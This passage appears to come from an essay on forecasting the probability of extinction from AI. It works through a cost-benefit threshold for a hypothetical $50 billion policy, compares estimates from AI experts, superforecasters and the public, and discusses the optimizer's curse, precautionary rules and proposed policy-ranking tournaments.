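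This is a good reason to collect numbers, provided that people use them in the same way. If one person writes 2% and another 1 in a million, and both mean "very unlikely", the figures suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist. Asking in more than one format therefore matters even to someone who wants the numbers only as an aid to discussion. In the forum discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, a supporter of forecasting research admits that the research has had far less impact than they had hoped, partly because forecasts are hard to connect to what decision-makers need.

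Decision-makers may not need a precise figure. Suppose a policy costs $50 billion and would cut the probability of extinction from AI by a tenth. If a government values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million and ignores future generations, the policy is worth its cost whenever the probability is above:

$50 billion ÷ (0.1 × 8 billion × $10 million) = 0.000625%, or 1 in 160,000

| Source of the estimate | Probability | Worth $50 billion? | Worth $100 million? |
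|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | Yes | Yes |
| AI experts, divided by 50,000 for the optimizer's curse | 1 in 1.7 million | No | Yes |
| The public, in odds after examples | 1 in 30 million | No | Yes |

Both sides of the best-known dispute in the tournament gave estimates far above 1 in 160,000, so the government would not have to settle that dispute. It would still have to decide whether the format of the question or the optimizer's curse had inflated both sides' estimates. For the cheaper policy, it could skip even that question, because a range is enough when all of it falls on one side of the threshold.

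The policy's effect is also uncertain. If it cut the risk by only a thousandth, the threshold for the $50 billion policy would rise to 1 in 1,600, still below the superforecasters' estimate. If it did nothing, no probability of extinction could justify it. One commenter on titotal's article similarly argued that what matters is how much each extra dollar or hour changes the outcome, and that the size of a threat is a poor guide to this.

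Morris mentions a more cautious rule, which some advocates of the precautionary principle support. Under this rule, if forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the lower figure as if it were the higher. The reader who proposed the consistency checks thought people were much more likely to write 0.001% when they believed 0.000001% than the reverse. If so, the rule would add a safety margin to numbers that were already too high.

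Karger also wondered whether researchers had focused on the wrong disagreement. People whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten might still agree that AI developers should be legally liable for harm. The institute has proposed tournaments in which two teams each predict how the other would rank a set of policies, which would show how much the teams agree on what to do.
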